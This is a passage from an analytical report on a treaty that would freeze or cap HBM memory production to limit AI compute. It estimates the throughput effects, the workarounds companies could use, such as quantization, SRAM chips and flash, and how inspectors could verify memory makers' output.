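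Each extra layer therefore requires thinner dies and narrower gaps. In SK Hynix's 16-layer HBM4, the DRAM dies are around 50 microns thick and the gaps are half as wide as in the 12-layer version. Sixteen 50-micron dies alone would be 800 microns tall, so the average must be somewhat lower. Such thin dies warp easily, and Lee said the main difficulty in making 16-layer stacks is controlling the warping while filling the narrow gaps.

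Heat is the other limit. Thinner dies contain proportionally more oxide, which conducts heat poorly, and faster wires concentrate more power in the same area. SK Hynix says the heat burden has grown 2.2-fold over the generations it compared. Patel and colleagues report that HBM failures are the most common cause of GPU failures in large data centres. SK Hynix has designed blocks that draw heat out of the stack, but it cannot add them to any generation whose design is already under way.

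Hybrid bonding would help with both height and heat, but Lee does not expect it to be ready before HBM5. Chiang (2026), in *HBM hybrid bonding delayed by 300°C heat and CMP dishing*, reports that cost and process-control problems could delay it further.

The height limit has moved before. JEDEC, an industry body, writes the HBM standards so that memory from different makers fits the same processors. It allowed 720 microns up to HBM3E and raised the limit to 775 for HBM4. Samsung had committed to hybrid bonding for HBM4, but the extra 55 microns made room for 16 layers with solder bumps. By July 2026, both Samsung and SK Hynix were reportedly ready to leave hybrid bonding out of HBM4 (Zafar, 2026, *Hybrid Bonding Was HBM4's Headline Upgrade*).

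The industry is now discussing a height limit of 825–900 microns for 20-layer stacks. Under the present limit, a 16-layer stack has about 46 microns for each die and its gap, if the height is divided evenly among the dies, including the base die. A 20-layer stack would have 37 microns at the present height and 43 at 900 microns, so makers would still need thinner dies or gaps than they use now. They would also have to change the logic side of the package, because existing equipment cannot take thicker logic wafers.

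A treaty could use JEDEC's technical definitions, but governments would need to set the limits themselves. AMD, Nvidia, Google and Micron contributed to the HBM4 standard (James, 2025), and such companies have a strong incentive to loosen limits that restrict them.

### What a freeze could fix

Governments could freeze any of several features. The limits below are examples close to current HBM4.

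| Feature | Example limit | What makers would give up | What they could still improve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers | 12 | 16-layer stacks, with a third more capacity | Denser dies and all aspects of speed |
| Speed per wire | 9.4 gigabits per second | HBM4E's 14–16 gigabits | The number of wires |
| Number of wires | 2,048 | HBM5's possible 4,096 | The speed of each wire |
| Height | 775 microns | An easier route to 20 layers | Thinner dies, hybrid bonding, speed |
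| Bonding method | Solder bumps only | More layers in the same height, somewhat better cooling | Taller stacks, speed |

A limit on layers is easy to check but would do little. HBM4E already holds 48 gigabytes in 12 layers, as much as HBM4 holds in 16, because each die stores 4 gigabytes instead of 3.

Nvidia's plans for Rubin Ultra, due in the second half of 2027, show how readily a chip designer gives up memory layers. Nvidia first announced a terabyte of memory per GPU, but Kwon reports that it has tested versions with 192 and 256 gigabytes, both less than the 288 in today's Rubin. Those capacities match eight 8-layer stacks of HBM4 and HBM4E, respectively.

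TrendForce attributes the tests to the DRAM shortage and to doubts about when 12-layer HBM4E will pass its tests. It says Nvidia mainly wants faster memory connections in this generation, so any saving is likely to come from using fewer layers. SemiAnalysis, cited in Wallstreetcn's *英伟达Rubin Ultra缩水*, adds that running AI models now depends more on the cost of bandwidth than on the cost of capacity. Using eight layers instead of 12 saves a third of the DRAM dies and leaves the bandwidth unchanged.

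A useful freeze would therefore limit a stack's total bandwidth. If it fixed only the speed of each wire or only the number of wires, makers could increase the other. For example, JEDEC's cheaper SPHBM4 standard has only 512 wires but is meant to provide bandwidth similar to HBM4's, according to *JEDEC releases new SPHBM4 standard to slash AI memory costs* (Shilov, 2026).

Governments could also limit bandwidth per square millimetre, as the American export rule does, to keep makers from switching to more, smaller stacks.

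A ban on hybrid bonding would be the easiest limit for makers to accept, because none of them depends on it for HBM yet. For the same reason, it would have almost no effect before HBM5.

### A freeze at 12-layer HBM4

The table below estimates what a freeze at HBM4 would prevent. The figures are calculated with the same assumptions as the earlier example of Llama 3 70B on a Rubin GPU. Every GPU in the table has Rubin's logic dies and eight stacks of memory.

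| Memory | Capacity | Bandwidth | Tokens per second, all users |
|---|---|---|---|
| HBM4, 12 layers, at Rubin's speed | 288 GB | 19.2 TB/s | 5,400 |
| HBM4, 12 layers, at 11.7 gigabits per wire | 288 GB | 24.0 TB/s | 6,800 |
| HBM4E, 8 layers, at 16 gigabits per wire | 256 GB | 32.8 TB/s | 8,900 |
| HBM4E, 12 layers, at 16 gigabits per wire | 384 GB | 32.8 TB/s | 10,000 |

With the same number of chips, a freeze at Rubin's present speed would make decode output 46% lower than with 12-layer HBM4E. A fleet of 100,000 GPUs would produce about 540 million tokens per second instead of about a billion. If the treaty allowed 11.7 gigabits per wire, the loss would be 32%. The loss for pretraining would be much smaller in either case.

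The 8-layer version of HBM4E would provide 64% more bandwidth than 12-layer HBM4 with a third fewer DRAM dies. A treaty that froze the number of layers at 12 but did not limit speed would therefore fail to prevent most of the improvement.

A freeze might prevent less than this in 2027. If HBM4E is late, TrendForce expects Rubin Ultra to use improved HBM4 at 11–12 gigabits per wire. Samsung and SK Hynix aim to begin volume shipments of 8-layer HBM4 to Nvidia in the second quarter of 2027 (Wang, 2026, *Samsung, SK Hynix eye 2Q27 shipments of 8-layer HBM4 to Nvidia*). If that memory goes into Rubin Ultra, a freeze at 12 gigabits would not affect Nvidia's main new product of the year.

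### More stacks in each package

Chip designers could respond to a freeze by putting more stacks in each package than Rubin's eight. In 2025 TSMC planned packages with 12 or more stacks for 2027. It now plans one with 20 stacks and about ten large logic dies for 2028 (TSMC, 2026). It expects up to 24 stacks in 2029, according to TrendForce's *TSMC Sees AI Wafer Demand Rising 11x From 2022–2026*, and up to 64 on a system the size of a whole wafer.

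Freezing every stack at 2.4 terabytes per second would not limit the bandwidth of a package. A package of 24 stacks would still have 57.6 terabytes per second, three times Rubin's.

But the larger packages also contain more logic. Rubin has four stacks for each logic die, whereas TSMC's 2028 design has about two. If the logic dies were as fast as Rubin's, each would have half as much bandwidth. To give each die more bandwidth, designers would have to fit more stacks along its edges. Electronic Design's *HBM4 and SPHBM4* describes a typical layout with two stacks on each long edge, or four per die. Designers could make room with smaller logic dies or other layouts, but these would involve tradeoffs.

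A GPU can have more stacks without using much more DRAM. A Rubin GPU contains 96 DRAM dies in eight stacks of 12. The same dies could be arranged in 12 stacks of eight, with the same capacity and a bandwidth of 28.8 terabytes per second. In the Llama example, that GPU would produce about 8,100 tokens per second, only 19% fewer than with 12-layer HBM4E. It would need four more base dies and a larger package, but it would not need more advanced memory.

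A designer who wanted to match the bandwidth of eight HBM4E stacks would need 14 stacks at Rubin's speed. Zafar reports in *Bernstein Warns NVIDIA’s Vera Rubin Racks Will Hit $9.1 Million* that Bernstein expects HBM4 to cost about $53 per gigabyte in 2027. At that price, six extra 12-layer stacks would add about $11,400 to the cost of each GPU. Using 8-layer stacks for all 14 would add only about $2,500. Neither figure includes packaging, and the lower one is optimistic because shorter stacks spread the cost of a base die over fewer gigabytes.

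A freeze alone would therefore raise the price of bandwidth without capping the total, which could keep growing quickly. TrendForce expects makers to ship 50–60% more HBM in 2027, measured in bits. If they also switched from 12-layer stacks to 8-layer ones, the number of stacks would rise by 125–140%, and so would the bandwidth added each year. The switch would provide that boost only once, but production would keep growing.

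A freeze would work better alongside a cap on the number of stacks. A thousand stacks frozen at Rubin's speed can deliver at most 2,400 terabytes per second, so inspectors could control total bandwidth by counting stacks.

### Research during a freeze

A ban on production would not stop makers from developing the next generations. HBM4E is already well advanced. Chen (2026) reported in *Samsung's HBM4E yield tops 70%* that the memory's reliability yield exceeded 70% in Samsung's internal tests. Samsung also hopes to start mass production of the DRAM process intended for HBM5 as early as late 2027, according to *Samsung targets late 2027 for 1d DRAM mass production* (Zafar, 2026).

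HBM4 gives a rough idea of how long a new generation takes to reach the market. SK Hynix shipped the first 12-layer samples in March 2025, and TrendForce expected mass production no earlier than the end of March 2026. During that interval of at least a year, customers tested the memory and Nvidia changed its requirements. HBM4E samples shipped in June 2026, so the same interval would put mass production in mid-2027 or later.

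If governments imposed a freeze but allowed this testing to continue, makers could finish HBM4E and wait. Once the freeze ended, they would still have to process wafers and build stacks, which takes months, and chip designers would need processors ready for the faster memory. If both makers and designers had prepared, the first products might appear within about half a year. This is a guess based on how long those steps take, since no maker has held back a finished generation before.

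By the end of a three-year freeze, HBM5 might be ready too. The bandwidth of new stacks could then jump from 2.4 terabytes per second to between 4 and 8. Chips installed during the freeze would still have the slower memory, so companies would not recover the lost computing power at once. But growth could accelerate sharply just as governments relaxed their controls.

Governments could lengthen the delay by banning samples to customers as well as mass production. Makers could continue research in their own labs, but they would have to do most of the year of joint testing after the freeze ended. A ban on hybrid bonding might delay them even longer, because companies improve their yields through practice. Patel and colleagues note that TSMC took a long time to reach volume production with the method even for logic chips. SK Hynix reportedly ordered its first hybrid-bonding system for mass production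 in early 2026, for about $15 million, so the makers are only beginning to gain that experience.

Research on the permitted generation would work against the freeze. A maker that raised its bond yield from 97% to 99% would get 28% more working 12-layer stacks from the same dies, which would make it cheaper to add stacks to each package.

Governments could avoid a sudden jump at the end by raising the limit gradually. If the permitted bandwidth per stack started at 2.4 terabytes per second and rose by 10% a year, it would reach about 3.2 after three years, well below what HBM4E samples deliver today.

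## Ways around a limit on memory

Less HBM means less AI work only if companies keep using memory as they do now. Under a cap or a freeze, developers would try to get more work from each gigabyte, and chip designers would look for other places to store data. (Smuggling is a separate problem.) The responses would take anywhere from weeks to about five years. The current shortage already shows which ones companies choose when HBM is expensive.

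### Software that needs less memory

Software changes are the quickest response because they work on chips companies already own. The simplest method is quantization, which stores each of a model's numbers in fewer bits. According to Patel and Singh, developers can reduce weights to three or four bits with little loss of accuracy, and one common method converts a model of 175 billion weights in a few GPU-hours. Intermediate results are harder to compress. In models with more than about 6.7 billion weights, a few values are around a hundred times larger than the rest, and a format with few bits cannot represent both sizes well.

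The table shows the calculated effect of quantization on the earlier example of Llama 3 70B, using a Rubin GPU with half its normal memory capacity and bandwidth. The calculation assumes that the quantized model's answers stay good enough to use.

| Weights | KV caches | Sequences that fit | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit | 16-bit | 27 | 1,800 |
| 4-bit | 16-bit | 40 | 2,700 |
| 8-bit | 8-bit | 55 | 3,700 |
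| 4-bit | 8-bit | 81 | 5,400 |

The last row matches the output of a GPU with all its memory at the original precision, because halving the size of every number exactly offsets halving the memory. However, a company can do this only once, and many already use low-precision numbers. In *Another Giant Leap*, Patel, Nishball and Chen (2025) expected the savings from lower precision to start running out at four bits.

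Developers can also design models that store less per token. In the original design, every attention head keeps its own keys and values. Llama 3 has groups of heads share them, and DeepSeek's models compress them into a short list of numbers, which makes the cache about ten times smaller than in the original design. A company has to choose the design before training a model, so this saving usually comes only with the next model. It helps most with long conversations and documents.

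Two other techniques reduce how much the chip reads:

- **Speculative decoding.** A small model guesses the next few tokens, and the large model checks them together, so it reads its weights once for several tokens. Patel, Xie and Nishball (2026), in *Nvidia*, put the usual gain at 1.5 to 2 tokens per reading. The small model needs memory of its own, often tens of gigabytes. The method suits fast chat services and the rollouts in reinforcement learning.
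- **Sparse attention.** The chip reads only the parts of the cache that seem relevant to the next token. If it read a tenth of each cache in the full-memory example, a step would take 4.8 milliseconds instead of 15, and output would triple. The whole cache still takes up space, because a later token may need any part of it. Patel and Singh also warn that general-purpose chips handle such irregular reading poorly, so the real gain would be smaller.

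Operators can also move caches out of HBM while nobody is using them. Patel and colleagues describe a common arrangement in which active caches stay in HBM, less active ones go to ordinary DDR memory, and rarely used ones go to flash storage. When a user returns to an old conversation, the operator reloads its cache instead of repeating the prefill. This frees HBM, but conversations in progress still need as much of it as before. Flash wears out with frequent rewriting, so agents that constantly load new documents need DDR.

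### Chips with less HBM

Chip designers can also put less memory in their next chips. Nvidia has reportedly tested versions of Rubin Ultra with 8-layer stacks and versions with fewer than the 16 stacks it announced, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly testing lower memory configs of Rubin Ultra*. TrendForce says several cloud companies are considering similar cuts in their own chips.

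Shorter stacks cost 10–20% more per gigabyte but less per stack, as 박 (2026) reports in *내년 HBM 평균가격 121% 뛴다…GPU 업계 '12단→8단' 검토*. *TrendForce sees HBM prices up 122% in 2027 as wafers run short* (Sean, 2026) reports a TrendForce forecast that HBM will average $3.70 per gigabit in 2027. At that price, replacing Rubin's eight 12-layer stacks with eight 8-layer ones would save about $1,700–2,300 per GPU.

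With 192 gigabytes of memory instead of 288 and the same bandwidth, the GPU would produce about 4,500 tokens per second in the Llama example, only 16% fewer than before, while using a third less DRAM. Designers could therefore avoid about half the effect of a one-third cut if governments capped gigabytes or wafers, but they would gain nothing under a cap on bandwidth.

Prefill leaves most of a GPU's memory bandwidth idle, so a more ambitious approach is to give it its own chip. In September 2025 Nvidia announced the Rubin CPX, a prefill chip with 128 gigabytes of GDDR7, the memory used in gaming graphics cards. It had one logic die, a memory bandwidth of about 2 terabytes per second and 60% of the Rubin GPU's 4-bit arithmetic speed. It needed no CoWoS packaging, and Patel and colleagues estimated that its memory would cost a fifth as much as the Rubin GPU's.

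Nvidia planned a rack with 72 Rubins and 144 CPX chips. Matching its arithmetic throughput with Rubins alone would have taken about 158 of them and 2.2 times as much HBM, based on the specifications at the time. But the rack fixed the ratio of prefill to decode capacity, and the best ratio changes with the model and its users.

Nvidia dropped the GDDR7 version of the CPX from its roadmap in March 2026 and showed chips based on Groq's technology instead, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia removes Rubin CPX accelerators from its roadmap* (2026). The analyst Ming-Chi Kuo later reported that Nvidia had restarted the project with 168 gigabytes of HBM4, as 李 describes in *郭明錤：英伟达重启推理预填充优化芯片Rubin CPX项目*. Production should begin in the first quarter of 2027. The new chip goes into separate racks, so customers can choose their ratio of CPX to Rubin chips, but Nvidia recommends one to one.

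Nvidia went back to HBM during a severe shortage, which suggests that it values the memory highly even for prefill. Kuo says HBM's larger capacity lets a tray of eight chips hold the caches for most long prompts. A cap might push Nvidia back to GDDR7, but it could start from its earlier design.

How much HBM a prefill chip saves depends on how much of the hardware does prefill, and the evidence on this conflicts. Kuo says that reading prompts and building caches make up more than half of inference work, whereas DeepSeek uses one machine for prefill for every ten that do decode. The figures differ partly because one measures work and the other machines, and a chip processes prefill tokens much faster than decode tokens. Prompt lengths also vary between services. The table shows the HBM saved compared with using full Rubins for everything.

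| Share of chips doing prefill | Prefill chip with GDDR7 | Prefill chip with 168 GB of HBM4 |
|---|---|---|
| One in two | 50% | 21% |
| One in eleven | 9% | 4% |

### Chips that hold the model in SRAM

A chip that keeps its whole model in SRAM needs no HBM. Two such designs are in use.

The first came from Groq, an American start-up. Nvidia paid it $20 billion to license its technology and hire most of its staff, according to Patel and colleagues. Samsung makes the resulting chip, the Groq 3 LPU, in a 4-nanometre process, and the die is almost as large as chip-printing allows. Each LPU has 500 megabytes of SRAM with a bandwidth of 150 terabytes per second, and a rack holds 256 LPUs.

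Nvidia has announced that the racks are in full production. In a test by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, the system ran Gemma 4 31B, a fairly small model, at 3,400 tokens per second with a context of 100,000 tokens. Nvidia says this was four times as fast as the nearest alternative.

The other design is from Cerebras, which makes a whole wafer into one chip. *A Comparison of the Cerebras Wafer-Scale Integration Technology with NVIDIA GPU-Based Systems* (Kundu, Kaur and colleagues, 2025) describes its WSE-3 from 2024. TSMC makes the chip in a 5-nanometre process. It covers 46,225 square millimetres and has 44 gigabytes of SRAM with a bandwidth of 21,000 terabytes per second.

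A model with a trillion weights takes up 500 gigabytes at four bits per weight. The table shows how many chips of each kind would be needed to hold it, to illustrate what doing without HBM would require. The chip counts leave no room for KV caches, and the wafer figures assume about 65 full-size dies per wafer and no defects.

| | Rubin | Groq 3 LPU | Cerebras WSE-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast memory per chip | 288 GB | 0.5 GB | 44 GB |
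| Chips needed | 2 | 1,000 | 12 |
| HBM stacks | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Logic wafers | 0.06 | 15 | 12 |
| Total bandwidth | 38 TB/s | 150,000 TB/s | 252,000 TB/s |

The SRAM designs replace 16 stacks of HBM with 200–250 times as much logic silicon. They are extremely fast, but few customers need that speed for everything. Kundu and colleagues estimate that a Cerebras system costs $2–3 million and uses 23 kilowatts, so 12 would cost about $30 million and use 276 kilowatts. They would also have only 28 gigabytes left for caches.

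The shortage of space for caches is the main weakness. Patel and colleagues conclude that LPUs on their own are too expensive for serving tokens on a large scale, because the weights take up so much of the SRAM that only a few users' caches fit. Ma and Patterson note that Groq and Cerebras had to add external DRAM as models grew.

Nvidia therefore splits each layer of the model between two kinds of chip. GPUs store the caches in HBM and do the attention step, which reads them, while LPUs hold the blocks of weights that process each token afterwards. How much HBM this saves depends on batch size. A rack of 72 Rubins has about 20.7 terabytes of HBM, and one copy of the trillion-weight model would fill 2.4% of it. If caches fill the rest, moving all the weights to LPUs reduces the data the GPUs read at each step by only about 2.4%. If a very fast service runs small batches, with only 500 gigabytes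 of caches in use, moving the weights halves the data the GPUs read.

LPUs would therefore help most with premium services that need quick answers. CRN's *Nvidia Puts Groq LPU, Vera CPU And Bluefield-4 DPU Into New Data* reports that Nvidia also sees them as chips for generating tokens with very little delay, while GPUs handle most of the work. Nvidia projects that adding LPUs to Rubin racks will, at best, produce 35 times as many tokens per megawatt from trillion-weight models.

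SRAM could not fully replace HBM. If a cap removed 36,000 Rubins a month, half the December 2026 rate, it would remove 10.4 million gigabytes of memory a month. Matching that capacity with LPUs would take 20.7 million chips, or about 320,000 wafers, a month. Epoch AI's estimates of the world's advanced logic output for 2025 come to roughly 270,000–320,000 wafers a month for all products.

A partial replacement is much easier, and a cap on memory alone would do nothing to stop it. The LPU uses no HBM, no advanced packaging and none of TSMC's scarce 3-nanometre capacity, so Nvidia can add LPUs without making fewer GPUs. This loophole would be largest if governments did not cap logic wafers. If they also limited the logic wafers used for AI, at Samsung as well as TSMC, each wafer used for LPUs would leave one fewer for GPUs.

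The next version may be easier to restrict. According to Patel and colleagues, Nvidia plans to have TSMC make it in a 3-nanometre process, with CoWoS packaging and a layer of SK Hynix DRAM bonded to the chip. It would then need most of the same scarce inputs as a GPU.

Other chip designers cannot use Groq's technology. TechInsights' *The Inference Bottleneck* (2026) lists a partnership with Cerebras among the options for Google, AMD, Amazon and Meta. The Cerebras design also works for pretraining, because it can keep the weights in external memory and stream them onto the wafer one layer at a time. Kundu and colleagues calculate that a single system with 8.4 terabytes of external memory could hold a trillion-weight model during training, but they do not estimate how long training would take.

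### Other kinds of memory

Replacing HBM with another kind of memory takes longer because it usually requires a new accelerator. The table compares the options with a stack of HBM4. Most figures are from Ma and Patterson, who call them a "ballpark comparison" and use a slower HBM4 than Rubin's. The GDDR7 row covers all the memory on the original Rubin CPX. The last column is bandwidth divided by capacity.

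| Memory | Capacity | Bandwidth | GB/s per gigabyte |
|---|---|---|---|
| HBM4 stack | 48 GB | 1,638 GB/s | 34 |
| SPHBM4 stack | Similar to HBM4 | Similar to HBM4 | Similar to HBM4 |
| GDDR7, whole set | 128 GB | 2,048 GB/s | 16 |
| LPDDR5 module | 16 GB | 51 GB/s | 3.2 |
| DDR5 module | 64 GB | 51 GB/s | 0.8 |
| High-bandwidth flash stack | 512 GB | 1,638 GB/s (reading) | 3.2 |

SPHBM4 would not help buyers get around a cap. It combines HBM4's stacked DRAM with a different base die, so a stack can connect through an ordinary package substrate. That saves on packaging, but each stack needs as much DRAM as an HBM4 stack and would count towards the cap in the same way.

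GDDR7 and LPDDR5, the low-power memory in phones, come from the same DRAM wafers as HBM, so a cap on HBM would leave more wafers for them. HBM uses three to four times as many wafers per bit as ordinary DRAM, according to Sean, so the wafers for one of Rubin's 36-gigabyte stacks could yield 108–144 gigabytes of ordinary memory. This ratio is higher than the twofold difference in density between SK Hynix's DDR4 and HBM3, probably because makers also lose dies during stacking.

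If that memory were LPDDR5, it would provide 350–460 gigabytes per second, less than a fifth of the stack's 2,400. If it were GDDR7, it would provide 1,700–2,300, assuming GDDR7 took up no more silicon than other DRAM. Converted wafers could therefore replace HBM's capacity several times over, and GDDR7 could also replace most of HBM's bandwidth.

GDDR7 is hard to connect because a logic die has limited room along its edges. The CPX could attach only 2 terabytes per second of GDDR7 bandwidth to one die. Matching the bandwidth of Rubin, which uses two dies, would take more than nine such dies. The CPX also lacked Nvidia's fast links between chips, which large models need during decode. Like SRAM, GDDR7 reduces the need for HBM but requires more logic.

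LPDDR is also in short supply. Nvidia decided in June 2026 to halve the LPDDR in each of its Vera Rubin modules because suppliers had promised too little for 2027, according to TrendForce's *NVIDIA Cuts Vera CPU Memory Configuration* (2026). A cap on HBM would ease this shortage once memory makers had converted production lines from HBM to LPDDR.

In *FengHuang*, Li and colleagues propose a way to make LPDDR fast enough. A new kind of chip connects every GPU to a shared pool of many modules of LPDDR6, the next version of LPDDR. While a GPU works on one layer of the model, the system fetches the data for the next, so the GPU needs only a little fast memory of its own. In simulations, four GPUs with such a pool matched or outperformed eight H200s, and the design reduced the fast memory needed by up to 93%. But nobody sells the connecting chip, and the pool would have to deliver roughly the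 bandwidth of HBM. At LPDDR5 speeds, matching each HBM4 stack in the table takes 32 modules.

High-bandwidth flash is the main option that needs few DRAM wafers. SanDisk proposed it, and SK Hynix later joined the work. Makers would stack flash dies as they stack DRAM dies in HBM. One stack could hold the trillion-weight model at four bits per weight, but reading the whole model once would take about 0.3 seconds. With eight stacks, it would take 38 milliseconds.

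Ma and Patterson think flash's drawbacks will keep it from completely replacing HBM. It wears out with repeated writing, so it suits weights and reference documents but not KV caches, which change with every token. It also takes microseconds to respond, far longer than DRAM. Supply is less of a problem. 张 (2026) reports in *存储紧张看不到头”，美光科技高管释放存储短缺强信号* that TrendForce expects a worsening glut of flash and falling contract prices in early 2027. A treaty that covered only DRAM stacks would leave flash unrestricted.

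Processing in memory puts small processors on the memory dies so that less data has to travel. Ma and Patterson credit it with five to ten times the bandwidth per watt of standard memory. But each processor works with a bank of only 32–64 megabytes, so developers would have to cut the trillion-weight model into roughly 8,000–16,000 pieces that rarely exchange data. Based on their experience at Google, Ma and Patterson consider this too hard for large models. They prefer to put processors on a separate die close to the memory, for example in the base die of an HBM stack. This would reduce power use by a factor of two to three, but it would still require HBM.

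Designers may eventually stack DRAM directly on the processor. According to 张, Micron's technology chief expects such products to reach the market in 2028–29 and become widespread in 2030–31, if engineers can keep the processor's heat from disturbing the DRAM above it. A quota that counts finished stacks might not cover these products, because a maker could add the layers to the processor one at a time and never produce a separate stack. A quota that counts TSV wafers would still cover many of them, but designs that join a single layer of DRAM to the processor might need new rules.

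### How much of a cap these responses could undo

Today's shortage already gives buyers a reason to make all of these savings, yet demand for HBM keeps growing. Micron expects supply to be tighter in 2027 and 2028 than in 2026. Its customers want more memory over the next five years than the company can promise, and they have committed $32 billion in prepayments and other funds, according to 张. This evidence does not suggest that buyers are close to doing without HBM.

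Demand for memory can grow even when the savings are large. When the CPX appeared, Patel and colleagues argued that cheaper tokens lead people to use more of them, which increases demand for decode and HBM. In an open market, companies use the memory they save to run more AI and then buy more memory. Under a cap, they could not buy more, but they could still run more AI on the memory they had, so every saving would directly weaken the cap.

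The relevant savings are those a cap would cause beyond what companies would make anyway. There may not be many in the next year or two, because HBM prices are already high enough to justify most of the cheap ways to save memory. The longer-term effect could be larger, because a permanent cap would remove the risk that HBM becomes cheap again soon after a company releases an accelerator built around flash or pooled LPDDR. A company that expects the shortage to end in 2030 may hesitate to develop one.

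The table gives the author's own estimates for a cap that halves the supply of HBM, based on judgement and the calculations above. Each figure is the share of lost decode output that a response could recover, counting only savings that would not have happened without the cap. No one has measured these figures.

| Response | When | Lost output recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Within a year | 10–20% |
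| 8-layer stacks, under a cap on gigabytes or wafers | 1–2 years | 0–10% |
| Prefill chips with little or no HBM | 1–2 years | 5–20% |
| SRAM chips, with logic uncapped | 1–3 years | 2–10% |
| Flash, pooled LPDDR and DRAM on the processor | 3–5 years | 10–30% |

The software figure is far below what the quantization example would allow because the large AI companies already use low-precision numbers, compressed caches and speculative decoding. The range for 8-layer stacks starts at zero because Nvidia seems to be adopting them even without a limit. The range for prefill chips is wide because the evidence conflicts on how much hardware prefill uses.

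The first four responses would together recover 18–74% of the loss if they were independent, but they overlap. A smaller cache, for example, leaves less for a separate memory-saving chip to save. A recovery of 20–50% over about three years seems more likely. With that recovery, halving the HBM supply would reduce decode output by 25–40%. To halve decode output, a government would have to cut HBM by roughly 58–67%, and by more in later years if flash or pooled LPDDR succeeded.

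## Checking that the memory makers comply

A cap tight enough to halve decode output would leave more than half of today's HBM equipment idle while buyers offered high prices for extra stacks. Makers would therefore have the capacity and the incentive to produce more than they declared. Inspectors could detect much of this undeclared production by counting materials at several manufacturing steps and comparing the counts.

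### What inspectors could count

The table shows what each 12-layer stack uses up. The TSV figure is 11 because the top die needs no TSVs.

| Step | What to count | Amount per stack |
|---|---|---|
| DRAM production | Wafers started, and the design on each | 12 working dies |
| TSV formation | Wafers that pass through the TSV tools | 11 working dies |
| Base-die supply | Base dies delivered and used | 1 |
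| Stacking | DRAM dies that the bonding machines place | 12 |
| Final testing | Stacks that pass and stacks that fail | 1 |
| Delivery | Stacks that reach packaging plants | 1, if it works |

Inspectors could also count the machines used to make HBM. Patel and colleagues report that the industry now states HBM capacity in terms of TSV capacity, so a register of TSV tools would give an upper limit on output. A register of bonding machines would give a second upper limit.

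In the example below, which uses invented figures, a maker declares that it finished 96,000 working stacks in a month. The example ignores dies that are partway through production, which real inspectors would have to include.

| Inspectors' count for the month | Figure | What it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Wafers through the TSV tools, with 300 working dies each | 4,400 | 120,000 stacks assembled |
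| Base dies used | 120,000 | 120,000 stacks assembled |
| DRAM dies placed by bonding machines | 1,440,000 | 120,000 stacks assembled |
| Failed stacks handed over for destruction | 12,000 | 108,000 working stacks |
| Stacks received by packaging plants | 90,000 | 90,000 working stacks |
| Increase in the maker's own store | 6,000 | 96,000 accounted for in total |

The first three counts all show that the maker assembled 120,000 stacks. Subtracting the failures leaves 108,000, but inspectors can find only 96,000. The missing 12,000 are enough for 1,500 Rubins.

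The maker might reply that 24,000 stacks failed instead of 12,000. Inspectors could not settle this from yield figures alone. At the bond yields used earlier, 97% and 99%, about 83,000 and 106,000 of the 120,000 stacks would work, and that difference is nearly twice the 12,000 stacks in dispute. Inspectors would need to see each failed stack and watch the maker destroy it.

A maker could also cheat earlier, by declaring good DRAM dies faulty and stacking them elsewhere. Patel and colleagues think wafer production causes more of the yield problem than stacking does, so high losses before stacking would not look suspicious. The hidden stacks would still need base dies, which might come from another company.

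If the cap limited bandwidth or gigabytes, inspectors would have to test samples as well as count stacks, because stacks vary in speed and capacity. Samsung (2026) announced that its HBM4 runs at 11.7 gigabits per second per wire and can reach 13, which is 38% faster than Rubin's current speed. Its 12-layer stacks hold 24 to 36 gigabytes.

### Whether TSMC could supply a second count

TSMC's sales records would show how many base dies a memory maker had bought from it, though TSMC does not make every base die. Because TSMC is in Taiwan, a South Korean or American memory maker could not falsify both its own records and TSMC's without help from a company under another government.

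| Maker | HBM4 base die | HBM4E base die |
|---|---|---|
| SK Hynix | TSMC | TSMC, possibly Intel too |
| Samsung | Samsung | Samsung, and reportedly TSMC for Nvidia's custom version |
| Micron | Micron | TSMC |

TrendForce reports that only SK Hynix relies on TSMC for its HBM4 base dies. Samsung uses its own 4-nanometre process, and Micron reportedly uses its own DRAM technology, according to The Korea Herald's *Nvidia-qualified chip marks pivotal step in Samsung’s push*. SK Hynix had about half of all HBM revenue in the second quarter of 2026, so TSMC's records might cover roughly half of HBM4.

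The records should cover more of the market with HBM4E. Micron will buy both standard and custom base dies from TSMC, according to its *Fiscal Q4 2025 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2025). It plans to increase production in 2027, according to TrendForce's *Micron More Upbeat on Outlook, Reportedly Sets 2027 HBM4E Ramp with TSMC* (2026). Samsung has reportedly agreed to Nvidia's request that it use TSMC's 3-nanometre process for a custom version, according to Shaik's *Samsung may use rival TSMC for Nvidia's custom HBM4E base dies* (2026). If SK Hynix stayed with TSMC, the records would cover about two-thirds of the market by revenue, plus part of Samsung's share.

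This improvement might not last. SK Hynix is reportedly considering Intel as a second supplier (Hsiao, 2026, *Samsung reportedly taps TSMC for custom HBM base dies*), and Samsung plans to make its HBM5 base die with its own 2-nanometre process (Wang, 2026, *Samsung to use 2nm process for HBM5 base die*). Samsung is the hardest of the three to check from outside because it can make the DRAM and the base die and stack them without another company. Inspectors would need access to its logic factories as well as its memory factories.

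TSMC's records would give only an upper limit on the number of stacks, because a maker could store some of its base dies for later instead of using them. Inspectors would have to count the unused dies too.

TSMC could provide a more complete outside count, because most stacks from all three makers go to its packaging lines. It could report how many stacks it received and how many accelerators it built with them.

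### Where the makers work

Inspectors would have to cover sites in at least South Korea, the United States, Japan, Taiwan and Singapore. The table lists the main sites where makers are adding capacity that could be used for HBM. The makers would also have to declare their older stacking lines when an agreement began.

| Maker | Site | Work | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SK Hynix | M15X, Cheongju, South Korea | HBM production | Expanding |
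| SK Hynix | West Lafayette, Indiana | Stacking, packaging and testing | Output due in the second half of 2029 |
| Samsung | P4, Pyeongtaek, South Korea | HBM production | Expanding |
| Samsung | New packaging plant | HBM packaging | Reportedly due in 2029 |
| Micron | Higashi-Hiroshima, Japan | DRAM, particularly for HBM | Expansion under construction |
| Micron | Taiwan | DRAM | Existing plants running; work on a new one halted |
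| Micron | Singapore | HBM assembly and testing | Output due in early 2027 |
| Micron | Idaho | DRAM | First wafers due in mid-2027 |

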